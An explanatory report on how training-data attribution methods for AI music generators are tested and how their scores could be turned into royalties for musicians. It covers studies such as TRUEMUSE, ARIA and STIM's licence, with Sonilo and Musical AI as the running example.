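Testing an attribution method requires knowing which recordings actually influenced the output. Even the developer of a large commercial model doesn't know this, because retraining the model without each recording in turn costs too much. Listening isn't a reliable test either. Someone who generates a bossa nova and sees a bossa nova recording at the top of the report will probably believe the result, whether or not that recording influenced the output.

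Researchers therefore build smaller cases in which they know part of the answer. Some fine-tune a finished model, or train it a little further, on a few chosen recordings and then check whether a method can find them. Others remove a method's top-ranked recordings and retrain the model, as described earlier. These cases are usually easier than tracing a commercial soundtrack, so a method that fails them probably won't work on Sonilo's models, and even a method that passes might not.

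### Searching for music a model has just learned

In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested similarity search on three text-to-music models: AudioLDM2, Mustango and Stable Audio Open. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model for each of the 50 melodies, 25 instruments, 50 musicians and 8 genres they wanted to trace. For each melody, they trained one copy of each model on a single clip. For each instrument, musician and genre, they trained two copies of each model, one on three clips and the other on six, for a total of 648 fine-tuned models.

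Each copy learned to connect its clips with a rare word. The researchers put that word into prompts, such as a request for a rock song by that musician, and generated 95,456 pieces. They then mixed the clips with 228,000 ten-second extracts of other music and searched for the closest matches to each piece. They mainly measured the share of the right clips that ranked in the top ten. A random ranking would put any given clip there about once in 22,800 tries.

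The searches did far better than that, but they missed most of the right clips. On average, the top ten results contained 46.5% of the right clips for instruments, 30.5% for musicians, 23.9% for melodies and 10.1% for genres. An instrument has a recognisable sound, but a melody can be played on different instruments and a genre has no single sound.

The choice of encoder made a large difference. The best was a version of MERT, a model trained to represent music. It found 39.7% of the clips, while an encoder built to compress audio found 12.9%. Yu and Liu raised MERT's figure to 44.1% by training an extra layer on pairs of generated pieces and their source clips.

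Results also depended on the generator. The searches found 48.7% of the clips behind Stable Audio Open's music but only 14.0% of those behind AudioLDM2's, probably because Stable Audio Open stays closer to what it has just learned. An accuracy figure for one generator may therefore be badly wrong for another. With melodies, the searches also found more of the clips when the prompt named a genre (36.5%) than when it described a scene or an accompaniment (17.8%). Footage is closer to a scene description than to a genre name, so Sonilo's soundtracks could be among the harder ones to trace.

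Yu and Liu also compared models trained on three clips with models trained on six, using the extra layer. The last two columns convert their percentages into an average number of clips:

| What they traced | Share found, 3 clips | Share found, 6 clips | Clips found, of 3 | Clips found, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 47.3% | 37.4% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Musicians | 35.2% | 21.4% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
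| Genres | 10.1% | 4.1% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Doubling the number of clips by a musician barely increased the number that the search found. A session player with 300 recordings in a catalogue might see one or two of them in a report and not know that the others had mattered.

The fine-tuning also made the task easier than it would be in practice. In the three-clip models, each clip was used in training about 1,000 times, while a recording in a large catalogue may be used only a few times. On the other hand, Yu and Liu counted only the fine-tuning clips as correct, although the models had already learned from large collections. The genre figures are the least reliable because the researchers set aside 15% of the items in each category for the final test, which is only one or two of the eight genres.

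The tests didn't include any method that examines a model's parameters. Researchers had not released the code for the existing ones, which often work only with a particular model.

### Methods that give every output the same answer

A method can produce a convincing list for one soundtrack and still be useless, if it would have produced nearly the same list for any other. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar set out to catch such methods without retraining. One of their checks takes the scores that a method gives to every training segment for one output and correlates them with the scores for another output. It then averages the result over all pairs of outputs, ignoring minus signs:

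κ = average of |correlation(scores for output j, scores for output k)|

If κ is close to 1, the method's results barely depend on what the model generated. For instance, if three outputs have pairwise correlations of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, κ is 0.99, and the same musicians would rank highest for all three.

The researchers first tried their checks on a model that writes piano music as notes instead of audio, using 5,000 training segments and 178 test excerpts. Other researchers had already retrained this model on many random subsets of the data, which provided an answer to compare against. They added up a method's scores for the recordings in each subset and measured how well the totals predicted the retrained model's behaviour. A perfect method would get 1 and a useless one about 0.

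TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, scored 0.318 with results averaged over ten models. Three simpler gradient methods scored 0.149, 0.112 and 0.089. All four scores were far below 1, and the model tested was far smaller than a commercial generator.

TRAK also had the lowest κ, at 0.022, and κ put the other methods in the same order as retraining did. Han, Panahi and Tatar report that all four of their diagnostics matched the retraining order exactly, but their published figures support this only for κ and a related measure. The other two diagnostics rank GradDot, the least accurate method, ahead of at least one other method. With only four methods, a random order would also match one time in 24, so the diagnostics need more testing before anyone uses them in place of retraining.

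The researchers then tested an audio generator trained on 67,219 tracks, which would have been too expensive to retrain in the same way. The generator first plans the musical content, then produces a rough version of the sound, and finally fills in the detail. At the rough-sound stage, TRAK, the method that had done best on piano music, failed almost completely. Its κ was 0.991, meaning that it ranked the training data almost identically for every output. Grad-Cos, which compares the directions of gradients, did the same, with a κ of 0.997. TRAK passed at the planning stage, where its κ was only 0.076.

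Passing is only a minimum requirement. A method that handed out random scores would have a κ near zero and still be worthless.

ARIA also splits influence by musical aspect. For each output, the researchers took the 300 highest-ranked tracks and tested whether they were more alike in rhythm, harmony or timbre than random groups of 300. With a method called FactGraSS at the planning stage, the top tracks were 2.47 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random groups, but slightly less alike in harmony. This suggests the method ranked tracks more by their sound than by their chords.

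The same measure can be very misleading. Grad-Cos had the highest timbre figure, 29.56, because it kept selecting the same 300 tracks, which happened to sound alike. When the researchers subtracted the pattern common to all outputs, its figure fell to −7.57.

A split like this would be useful to Musical AI, which reports on recordings and compositions separately. But the audio version of ARIA leaves out melody, because software still can't extract a melody reliably from a full mix. Anyone reporting a composition's share of a finished soundtrack faces the same problem.

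### When influence and resemblance part

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues compared influence with resemblance directly. They fine-tuned two sizes each of two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 pieces in 12 genres.

They split every attribution score into the global, group and specific parts described earlier. The global part accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores, 65.1%, when a method called TracIn was used on the larger InspireMusic model. With TRAK, it accounted for at most 4.3%. If the scores were random, it would account for about 0.2%.

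The study found that recordings with high global scores mostly had gradients pointing in a direction that many outputs shared. It found little support for the usual explanation of global influence, that some recordings have unusually large gradients. Grad-Cos, which ignores gradient size, had almost the same global share as GradDot, which takes it into account, so ignoring size may not fix the problem.

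A small global part doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because random scores would have one too. So the researchers tested two of the methods, TRAK and GradDot, by deleting data. They removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores at one level, fine-tuned the model again and compared it with a model fine-tuned without 3,000 random segments. If the scores identified influential segments, the first model should have been less likely to produce the targeted outputs.

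When the models were retrained without the segments ranked highest for a particular prompt, the audio generated from that prompt became less likely, on average, for both methods, all four models and all three levels. In the small MusicGen model, removing the segments that TRAK ranked highest made each unit of the generated audio about 0.7% less likely, compared with similar outputs from other prompts. Because the test involved retraining, this is good evidence that the scores contain information about influence. But the test removed 3,000 segments at a time, a tenth of the training data, so it doesn't show that the method can tell two individual guitarists apart.

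The researchers also grouped outputs with similar scores, meaning they drew on similar parts of the training data, and checked whether these outputs sounded alike. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with about 8% by chance. Timbre matched most often, at 28.4% compared with 11.7% by chance.

Han, Liu and colleagues conclude that the groups are unrelated to genre or to the audio features they measured. This slightly overstates their results, since some of the figures are more than twice the chance level, but genre clearly explains very little. They don't know what the groups represent. A generated folk song and a generated techno track may depend on many of the same recordings for reasons no listener would notice.

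Similarity search can't detect this sort of influence. It did reasonably well in Yu and Liu's test partly because the models had just been trained on a few clips hundreds of times, which made their output more like those clips.

### Checking MixAudio's records

Kim and colleagues tested whether the recordings in MixAudio's log influence the music, and whether the model sometimes copies recordings that are missing from the log. Twelve of the 13 authors work at Neutune, the company behind MixAudio, and three of the authors were the listeners who judged the copies. They also developed musicDNA, one of the search tools they compared.

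MixAudio generated 15,034 separate parts for a test set of 6,810 sections of music. When the researchers replaced only the reference recording, the generated part's timbre had a similarity of 0.89 to the new reference. Similarity to the old reference fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level of two unrelated clips. When they replaced the accompanying mix, the harmony followed the new mix about as closely as a real musician's part follows its own accompaniment. A rival generator, ACE-Step v1.5, also followed the timbre of the reference but largely did not follow the harmony of the mix.

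Few of the other tests can isolate the effect of a single recording in this way.

To look for copies, the researchers used four search tools to compare 994 generated parts for melodic instruments with the training data. For half of the parts, they gave the model the exact inputs used for a training track, which is when copying is most likely. The tools flagged 171 parts, and the listeners confirmed 32 as copies. In 31 cases, the copied recording was a duplicate of one the user had supplied, so the log already listed the right owner. The remaining copy was missing from the log. The model reproduced it in all eight attempts with the original inputs, and in none of eight attempts without the accompanying mix.

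Among the search tools, musicDNA found 29 of the 32 copies, Sony AI's CLEWS found 22, and CLAP, a general audio encoder that other developers have used to look for copying, found one. A test that compares a model's internal codes, similar to one that MusicGen's developers used, found none. A developer who reports finding no copies may therefore have used a tool that can't detect them.

musicDNA also raised many false alarms. Of the 59 parts it flagged, 30 were not copies. And since nobody listened to the parts that every tool passed over, the true number of copies could be higher. The audit left out bass, drums and vocals.

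### Copies, styles and genres

Tracing seems to get harder as the source becomes less specific, though these results come from different measures and aren't directly comparable. The best tool found about nine in ten of the known copies. For a musician's style, Yu and Liu's searches found about a third of the right clips when there were three and about a fifth when there were six. For a genre, they found a tenth or less.

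No encoder did well at everything. Yu and Liu got their best results with MERT, but in Kim and colleagues' audit, most of the parts that a later version of MERT flagged resembled the training music only in sound. A company that wants to both catch copies and trace styles will probably need more than one tool, and should report the accuracy of each.

Shared patterns probably matter most for background music made for video. A customer who uploads footage of a beach holiday wants something cheerful and unobtrusive, and stock composers write thousands of tracks like that. The model's output is likely to draw on what those tracks have in common. It will rarely copy one of them closely, and it may not sound like any particular artist. Symphonic's independent artists may have more recognisable styles, but Sonilo says the music it used for its first model came from Shutterstock's stock catalogue.

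Test results are therefore weakest for the kind of tracing Sonilo needs most. When tracks are interchangeable, like the 500 ukulele tracks in the earlier example, a share for the whole group would be more meaningful than a 12% share for one composer, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the credit within the group.

Sound effects could be easier to trace, since a particular engine or door has its own sound, much as an instrument does, but none of these studies tested them.

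### What a percentage can mean to a musician

None of the four studies checked whether a percentage was right. Yu and Liu measured whether the correct clips appeared near the top of a list, and the deletion tests measured whether a large group of segments mattered. A method can do well on both and still get the amounts wrong. Suppose three musicians contributed 50%, 30% and 20%. One method might report 48%, 32% and 20%, and another 90%, 9% and 1%. Both get the order right, but the second reports only one-twentieth of the third musician's actual contribution.

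Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *What's a Credit Worth?*, which compared attribution scores with the results of removing one creator's whole catalogue at a time. They used Stable Audio Open with 22 catalogues of freely licensed music, and a second model with the melodies and chords of 100 catalogues. Two methods could rank the creators in much the same order but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. Dividing each score by the total would remove a difference in scale that was the same for every creator, but not one that varied between creators.

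For some creators, a higher score went with a smaller true contribution. This happened for 6 of the 22 audio catalogues with one method and 3 with the other.

Sony's method produces a score for each track, and turning those scores into artists' shares would need much more work, as Complete Music Update pointed out. The press has sometimes described the technology as if it could already do this. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, for example, reported that Sony's research could attribute 30% of a generated track to the Beatles and 10% to Queen.

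A figure for a whole year may be more trustworthy than a figure for one soundtrack, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of outputs. A consistent bias towards certain recordings won't cancel out, and it is hard for a musician to spot because a steady 3% looks more reliable than a number that varies.

The way a company adjusts its scores also affects the results. Han, Liu and colleagues listed the 50 segments with the highest specific scores for each output, then changed how they grouped the outputs. About half of the 50 dropped off the list with the simplest methods, and between 20% and 36% did with the more refined ones. A composer could therefore drop out of a report because an engineer grouped the outputs differently, even though the model and the soundtrack were the same.

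If Musical AI reports that a guitarist contributed 3% to a soundtrack, existing research gives her little reason to treat 3% as more accurate than 1% or 6%. A very strong match may mean the soundtrack copies her music, so she could reasonably ask someone to listen to it. A low percentage, or none, isn't good evidence that her music made no difference.

### Testing Musical AI and Sonilo

Musical AI's method may be more accurate than those in these studies, but the company doesn't appear to have published an accuracy test. At its 2024 demonstration for SOCAN, Sean Power said that such technology defied the popular belief that attribution is impossible, according to SOCAN Magazine. People watching a demonstration can't tell whether a ranked list of songs is right unless they already know the answer.

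ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) gives no error rate for the software. SOCAN will be able to judge whether Musical AI's results are plausible, but not whether they are correct, unless some of the AI-generated music in the pilot comes from a developer that reveals its training data and is willing to retrain its model.

Sonilo's models also differ from those in the four published studies. The company calls its models "video-native", while the studies used generators that respond to text or audio.

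Musical AI could run a useful first test at little cost. It could mix some of Symphonic's recordings, which Sonilo presumably didn't use to train V1.1, into the Shutterstock catalogue, then analyse soundtracks from V1.1 without knowing which catalogue each recording came from. Any credit given to a Symphonic recording would be an error, unless Sonilo had also received the same music from another supplier. If Symphonic's tracks received as much credit as similar tracks from Shutterstock, the software would be measuring resemblance rather than influence.

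A fuller test would require Sonilo to retrain a model several times, each time leaving out different music. It could omit one composer's catalogue, a few hundred interchangeable tracks, or a single recording that the model was known to copy. Musical AI would report its percentages before seeing the results. An outside researcher would then measure how much less likely each soundtrack had become without the missing music, using real customer footage and repeating each run to allow for chance. The researcher should also compare Musical AI's errors with those of an ordinary similarity search and of a rule that gives every recording an equal share, since there is little point in paying for software that can't beat an equal split.

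Retraining a commercial model from scratch many times would be expensive, but fine-tuning is a cheaper substitute. Han, Liu and colleagues ran 412 rounds of fine-tuning for their deletion tests in about 830 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $1,700 at an assumed $2 an hour. Sonilo could run the same kind of test with a batch of Symphonic's recordings, although the result would only cover music added during fine-tuning.

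The test also needs someone other than Sonilo or Musical AI to hold the list of removed recordings. Venable suggested in September that the Music Technology Coalition could test attribution methods. SOCAN could also run such tests if a developer agreed to take part. Its members would want the error rate for individual songwriters as well as the average.

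## How could an attribution score become a payment?

A company could set aside part of its revenue and divide it among recordings according to their attribution scores. Sonilo hasn't said whether it will do this. Zhang and colleagues found that current scores are usually too noisy to support royalties, and that fixed fees would suit most musicians better. The payments could also be tiny. With plausible figures for a subscription service, a recording with 60% of the credit for a soundtrack would earn less than two cents.

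### Fees and revenue shares

Suppose a developer trains a model on 90,000 tracks from a stock library and 10,000 recordings from a distributor. The developer could pay each supplier a fixed fee before training. The suppliers would know the amount in advance and nobody would need to trace the model's output back to recordings, but the suppliers would earn no more if the model became very successful.

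The developer could share its revenue instead. If it set aside $200,000, an equal split would give each supplier $100,000, while a split by catalogue size would give the library $180,000 and the distributor $20,000. If attribution software assigned 30% of the credit to the distributor's recordings, a split by score would give the library $140,000 and the distributor $60,000. A revenue share also passes some of the business risk to musicians, since a developer with no sales would owe them nothing. Many contracts could combine an upfront fee with a later royalty.

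Sonilo hasn't disclosed which of these it uses. It promises "artist compensation" on its site without saying how that works. Symphonic's chief executive, Jorge Brea, called the Sonilo deal "a direct, paid way to take part in AI music", according to Hypebot, but he gave no formula either. The only public rules cover what the suppliers do with the money they receive. Symphonic passes on 80% under its general programme, and Shutterstock divides its contributors' portion by how much content each supplied, not by influence.

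### A royalty model based on YouTube

*Computational Copyright* adapts YouTube's Content ID system, which can pass a video's revenue to the owner of a song it contains. A generated soundtrack usually contains no existing song to recognise, so the adapted version, Generative Content ID, uses training data attribution instead.

The developer pools its income from subscriptions, licences and adverts, works out how much each output brought in, and divides that sum according to influence. In simplified form:

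royalty for recording z = Σ s(z, x) × r(x)

Here s(z, x) is recording z's share of the credit for output x, r(x) is the royalty money for that output, and Σ means adding up the results for all outputs. A recording with 10% of the credit for an output with $5 in royalties and 2% of the credit for an output with $20 in royalties would earn 50 cents plus 40 cents, or 90 cents.

The value of r(x) depends on whether the developer pools its customers' money. Spotify combines all its subscribers' fees and divides them by total plays. SoundCloud and Deezer have used a "user-centric" model, in which each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists that person played. Suppose two customers of a music generator each contribute $3 in royalties, and one makes 100 outputs while the other makes 10. Each output is worth about 5.5 cents if the developer pools the money. If it keeps each customer's money separate,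 the first customer's outputs are worth 3 cents each and the second's are worth 30 cents.

Sonilo would also have to decide which outputs count towards payments. It offers customers several versions of a soundtrack, and most people probably keep only one. The researchers suggest weighting each output by how much people use it, using a measure such as streams or licences. A discarded version would then earn nothing. They also prove that, for models that generate music one note at a time, a recording's influence on a passage is the sum of its influence on each note. A developer could therefore score only the fifteen seconds a customer used.

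To test the approach, the researchers repeatedly retrained two models that generate music as notes, leaving out random groups of training pieces each time. They compared the results with predictions from LoGra, a gradient method designed to limit the computation needed for large models. The rank correlation between the predictions and the retraining results was 0.354 for classical piano and 0.410 for pop songs. Three measures of musical similarity had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.068 for the pop songs.

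The researchers also identified "hidden influencers", training pieces that sound unlike an output but contributed a lot to it. Removing them made the output less likely. A royalty system based on resemblance would not pay the owners of these pieces. This could happen at Sonilo if Musical AI calculates its scores by comparing finished audio.

LoGra's score of 0.410 is well below a perfect 1, though the study describes the method as a faithful substitute for retraining. Even good rankings don't guarantee the right amounts.

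Even with perfect scores, the developer would still have to decide how many recordings to pay for per output and how to split the money. If three recordings had 60%, 30% and 10% of the credit, the developer could split the money in those proportions or equally. It could also weight the recordings by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which would give them about 55%, 27% and 18%.

The researchers simulated these rules with 500 outputs and 28,000 training pieces. The table shows how much of the money went to the highest-earning tenth of the pieces:

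| How each output's royalty was split | 10 pieces paid per output | 100 pieces paid | 500 pieces paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 69.5% | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| By score | 74.9% | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| By rank | 87.6% | 56.0% | 45.7% |

A company could therefore move much of the money from one group of musicians to another without changing any scores. The figures for 10 pieces probably exaggerate the inequality in a real service. With 500 outputs there were only 5,000 payments, so at least 82% of the pieces had to go unpaid. A service with millions of outputs might spread the money more widely, unless its attribution method kept ranking the same recordings highest.

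### When a fixed fee works better

Four of the researchers who developed Generative Content ID also worked with Luyang Zhang on *What's a Credit Worth?*, which asks how a contract should allow for unreliable scores. In their model, a developer pays the owner of each catalogue

payment = f + ρ × â × π

where f is a fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the catalogue's measured contribution and π is the developer's revenue. With revenue of $1 million, a measured contribution of 2%, a fee of $5,000 and a royalty rate of 25%, the owner would get $5,000 plus a quarter of $20,000, or $10,000 in total.

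The model assumes that musicians prefer a steady income. It takes their expected payment and subtracts a penalty that grows with how much the payment varies. A number called α sets the size of the penalty and is higher for more cautious musicians.

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the scores with a quantity they call informativeness:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

The true contribution is a*. Cov(â, a*) measures how far the score and the true contribution rise and fall together, and Var(â) measures how much the score varies. Dividing the first by the second gives I, the average rise in the true contribution when the score rises by one point. If I is 0.1, a catalogue whose score goes up by ten points has probably contributed about one point more.

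The recommended royalty rate is I/α, kept between 0 and 100%. For a musician with an α of 2, perfect attribution (an I of 1) gives a rate of 50%. The rate falls to 25% if I is 0.5, and to 2.5% if I is 0.05. The fixed fee covers the rest of what the musician needs to accept the deal, so the noisier the attribution, the more of the musician's pay should come from the fee instead of royalties.

This result depends on the researchers' added goal that payments should follow contributions. In their basic model, a developer that wanted only profit would pay a fixed fee even if attribution were perfect, because with a variable royalty it would have to compensate musicians for the risk and would get nothing in return. Under that model, Sonilo would have no direct financial reason to pay royalties, although a distributor could demand them.

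The researchers calculated informativeness for 22 audio catalogues. In the median catalogue, the variation in true contributions was about a twentieth of the variation due to noise. With α set at 2, neither of the two attribution methods they tested was precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee for any catalogue. When they assumed musicians were less cautious, royalties beat a fixed fee for one catalogue, a set of 31 classical tracks, under a method called D-TRAK. But the other method, EKFAC, appears to have given that same catalogue scores that moved in the wrong direction. Royalties did not beat a fixed fee for any of the 100 catalogues of melodies and chords, with either of the methods tested on them.

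In the researchers' simulation, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25- to 40-fold to close half the gap between current scores and perfect ones.

The case for fixed fees also assumes that how musicians are paid doesn't affect what they contribute. When the researchers assumed instead that musicians would put in more effort for more money, and that the scores were right on average, a royalty rate of about 98% best encouraged effort. Royalties can't change the effort that went into tracks already in Shutterstock's library when Sonilo licensed them, but they could affect what composers record next.

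In *Attribution-by-design*, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) also consider current attribution estimates too uncertain. They propose tracking sources as the music is generated. As with MixAudio's log, payment for training would need a separate rule.

### STIM's licence in Sweden

STIM has written both kinds of payment into one licence. The licence's first customer, in September 2025, was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets fans make covers and AI-generated songs. According to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, a statement by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, STIM began with a limited repertoire to test the scheme. The first version included only works whose songwriters and publishers STIM had asked individually.

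Simon Gozzi of STIM told Desmarais (2025), in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*, that AI companies pay a "mix of licensing fees and revenue shares". STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence, and the money from generated music according to attribution. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM looks instead at how the AI service used each work in its training data.

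Suppose a licence covers 1,000 works and brings in $10,000 for training and another $10,000 from generated music. Every work would get $10 for training. A work with 2% of the credit for the generated music would get a further $200, but only if STIM trusted the scores.

STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and initially requires developers to submit monthly analyses of their outputs, partly so it can evaluate the technology. This seems a sensible response to the noise Zhang and colleagues found, because every songwriter gets something and STIM can ignore scores it doesn't trust.

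Sonilo couldn't copy the arrangement unchanged. STIM's *License for AI services* excludes large advertising campaigns, television, radio and film unless the parties agree separately, and Sonilo sells soundtracks for several of these uses. The licence also requires developers to ensure that generated music doesn't reduce royalties for conventional music. Sonilo already bans customers from releasing its tracks on Spotify, which would help it meet that condition.

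The licence relies on "neutral, third-party" attribution. STIM's preferred provider is Sureel, which Warner now owns. *5 Lines of Code Worth Asking For*, by platformstream, reports that Songfox has also taken on Musical AI as a partner. It is unclear whether Musical AI's scores will count towards any STIM payments.

When the scheme was new, *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* found no published examples of payments made under the licence, and no figures seem to have come out since. More works may soon be available because STIM's members created a separate category for AI rights, effective from June 1, 2026. Under the new rules, creators must still approve each work before an AI company can license it (STIM, 2026).

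### A hypothetical payment

Suppose a customer pays $14.99 for a month of Sonilo's Pro plan, the price IndieBots lists, and Sonilo sets aside 20%, or about $3.00, for musicians' royalties. If the customer generates 100 soundtracks that month, the royalties come to about 3 cents per soundtrack. A recording scored at 60% on one of them would earn 1.8 cents, or 1.4 cents after a distributor keeps 20%. Apart from the subscription price, these figures are invented, and Sonilo hasn't announced such a royalty.

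Here is what different scores would pay on the same assumptions:

| Score | Royalty for one soundtrack | After the distributor's 20% | After the distributor's 20%, for 100,000 soundtracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.80 cents | 1.44 cents | $1,439 |
| 30% | 0.90 cents | 0.72 cents | $720 |
| 6% | 0.18 cents | 0.14 cents | $144 |
| 3% | 0.09 cents | 0.07 cents | $72 |
| 1% | 0.03 cents | 0.02 cents | $24 |

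An error on one soundtrack costs almost nothing. But if a guitarist contributed 3% to 100,000 soundtracks and the software consistently attributed only 1% to her, she would lose $48 of the $72 she was owed. If it attributed 6% to her, she would be overpaid by $72, which would come out of other musicians' shares.

The choice of which recordings to count can matter even more. In the earlier example of a report listing three recordings, the top one had 60% of the credit among those three but only 2.9% across the whole catalogue. Its owner would get 1.4 cents based on the first share and 0.07 cents based on the second, for the same measured influence. If the royalty also had to cover the composition, the owner of the recording would get even less.

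### Is it worth paying such small sums?

Few recordings are likely to earn much from these payments. At a steady 3%, a recording would have to contribute to about 139,000 soundtracks to earn its owner $100. Musicians may reasonably ask why they should license their work for fractions of a cent. One answer is that streaming services also pay that little per play, and those payments add up for people with many recordings or a very popular one.

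The cost of tracing is a bigger problem. By the earlier estimate, Sony AI's unlearning method would cost about $80 per output, while each soundtrack in the example provides 3 cents in royalties for musicians. Even a method that cost one cent per output would cost a third as much as the royalties.

Sonilo could save money by tracing a random sample of its soundtracks and applying the results to all of them. This should work well for recordings that have a small influence on many soundtracks, but poorly for those that have a strong influence on only a few. If Sonilo traced 1,000 of 100,000 soundtracks, the sample would have about a 90% chance of missing a recording that shaped only ten of them, and the recording's owner would then get nothing. If the sample did include one of the ten, the owner would be paid far too much.

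A fixed fee avoids both problems. A fee of $2 per track would equal the royalties from nearly 2,800 soundtracks at 3%, after the distributor's cut.

### Duplicates and generic music

Some people will try to cheat. Suppose a developer divides each soundtrack's royalty equally among the ten recordings that most resemble it. If a composer's ukulele track is one of the ten, she gets 10%. If she also uploads nine near-copies under other titles, her ten versions might take all ten places, and she would get the whole royalty.

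A method that measured influence by removing one recording at a time would have the opposite problem, because interchangeable tracks would each score close to zero. The cheat would fail, but an honest composer could also lose her royalty if a stranger copied her track.

Scoring whole catalogues, as Zhang and colleagues do, would largely solve this when the copies are all in one account. It wouldn't catch someone who spread them over several accounts, so a distributor would also need to search for near-duplicates before licensing its catalogue. The developer has some protection because a new upload can't influence a model until somebody trains the model on it. Splitting a fee equally among tracks is no safer, since someone who uploaded ten copies would collect ten shares.

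Musicians could also manipulate the scores directly if they reported them themselves. Zhang and colleagues show that a musician would benefit from making her scores look steadier than they were, and that changing the fee or royalty rate can't remove this incentive as long as she earns some royalty. They recommend having someone else calculate the scores, as Musical AI would for Sonilo.

Royalties could also reward bland music. A similarity search would probably give a typical cheerful ukulele track some credit for thousands of holiday videos, while a strange and original piece might rarely appear. That would encourage composers to make more ukulele tracks. If tracks were instead scored by how much the model's output changed when each one was removed from the training data, the ukulele players would get almost nothing, because many similar tracks would remain.

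Rewarding ordinary music may not be unfair if that is what customers want, but a developer that depends on it too heavily could lose its more distinctive musicians. In Zhang and colleagues' model, when everyone gets the same contract, the musicians with the best alternatives leave first. They often have unusual styles that the developer can't recreate by mixing the remaining music. Venable also thinks the way AI companies pay is central to whether human creators keep investing in their work.

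### Could developers gain by shifting the credit?

Keating, Torp and colleagues argued in *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026) that paying by attribution score gives AI companies an incentive to undermine the scores. They say a developer can keep using an author's work while moving the credit to material it doesn't have to pay for.

Researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular public-domain books. In each test, they treated 15 as books whose authors were owed money and the other 5 as free. For each generated text they analysed, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 training passages with the highest scores. The paid authors received 72 cents of every dollar.

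The researchers then trained the model further on the paid authors' books and had it partly unlearn the free ones. This should have increased the paid authors' share by making the model rely more on them, but their share fell to 26 cents when the researchers calculated the scores with TRAK and to 60 cents with LoGra.

Credit moved towards the books the model had been made to forget. The researchers say this happened because badly predicted items tend to have large gradients and therefore high scores.

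The experiment is good evidence that scores can move in the wrong direction, but weaker evidence that a company would profit from making them do so. After the changes, an AI judge matched the generated text to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But when the model was given text by the paid authors that it hadn't seen before, it correctly guessed the next piece only 48% of the time, down from 68%. Further training on the paid books without any unlearning cut the authors' share by only 7% to 9%, and it also made the predictions worse.

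Several of the paper's assumptions could hold for music. Music models also learn by following gradients, and developers often fine-tune them. The researchers count as free any material a company has already licensed, so Sonilo could have plenty of it. If Sonilo had paid Shutterstock a flat fee but owed Symphonic's artists a royalty based on their scores, it would save money whenever credit moved from a Symphonic recording to a Shutterstock track. Sonilo hasn't disclosed its terms with either company, so it may pay them differently.

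The argument also depends on the scores coming from gradients, which Musical AI may not use. If it compares finished audio, this trick shouldn't work, because a soundtrack that sounded like a Symphonic recording would still match it. In the experiment, the outside attribution company had the exact model and all the training data. Musical AI might have less access, which would make manipulation harder to detect. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a music generator, where the unlearning might make the music audibly worse.

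A different payment rule would remove most of the incentive. Sonilo could promise a fixed share of its revenue to the musicians who are owed royalties and leave everything else out of the calculation. In the example of the $14.99 subscription, it would pay 3 cents per soundtrack regardless of the scores. Further training could still move money from one musician to another, but it would not save Sonilo any money.
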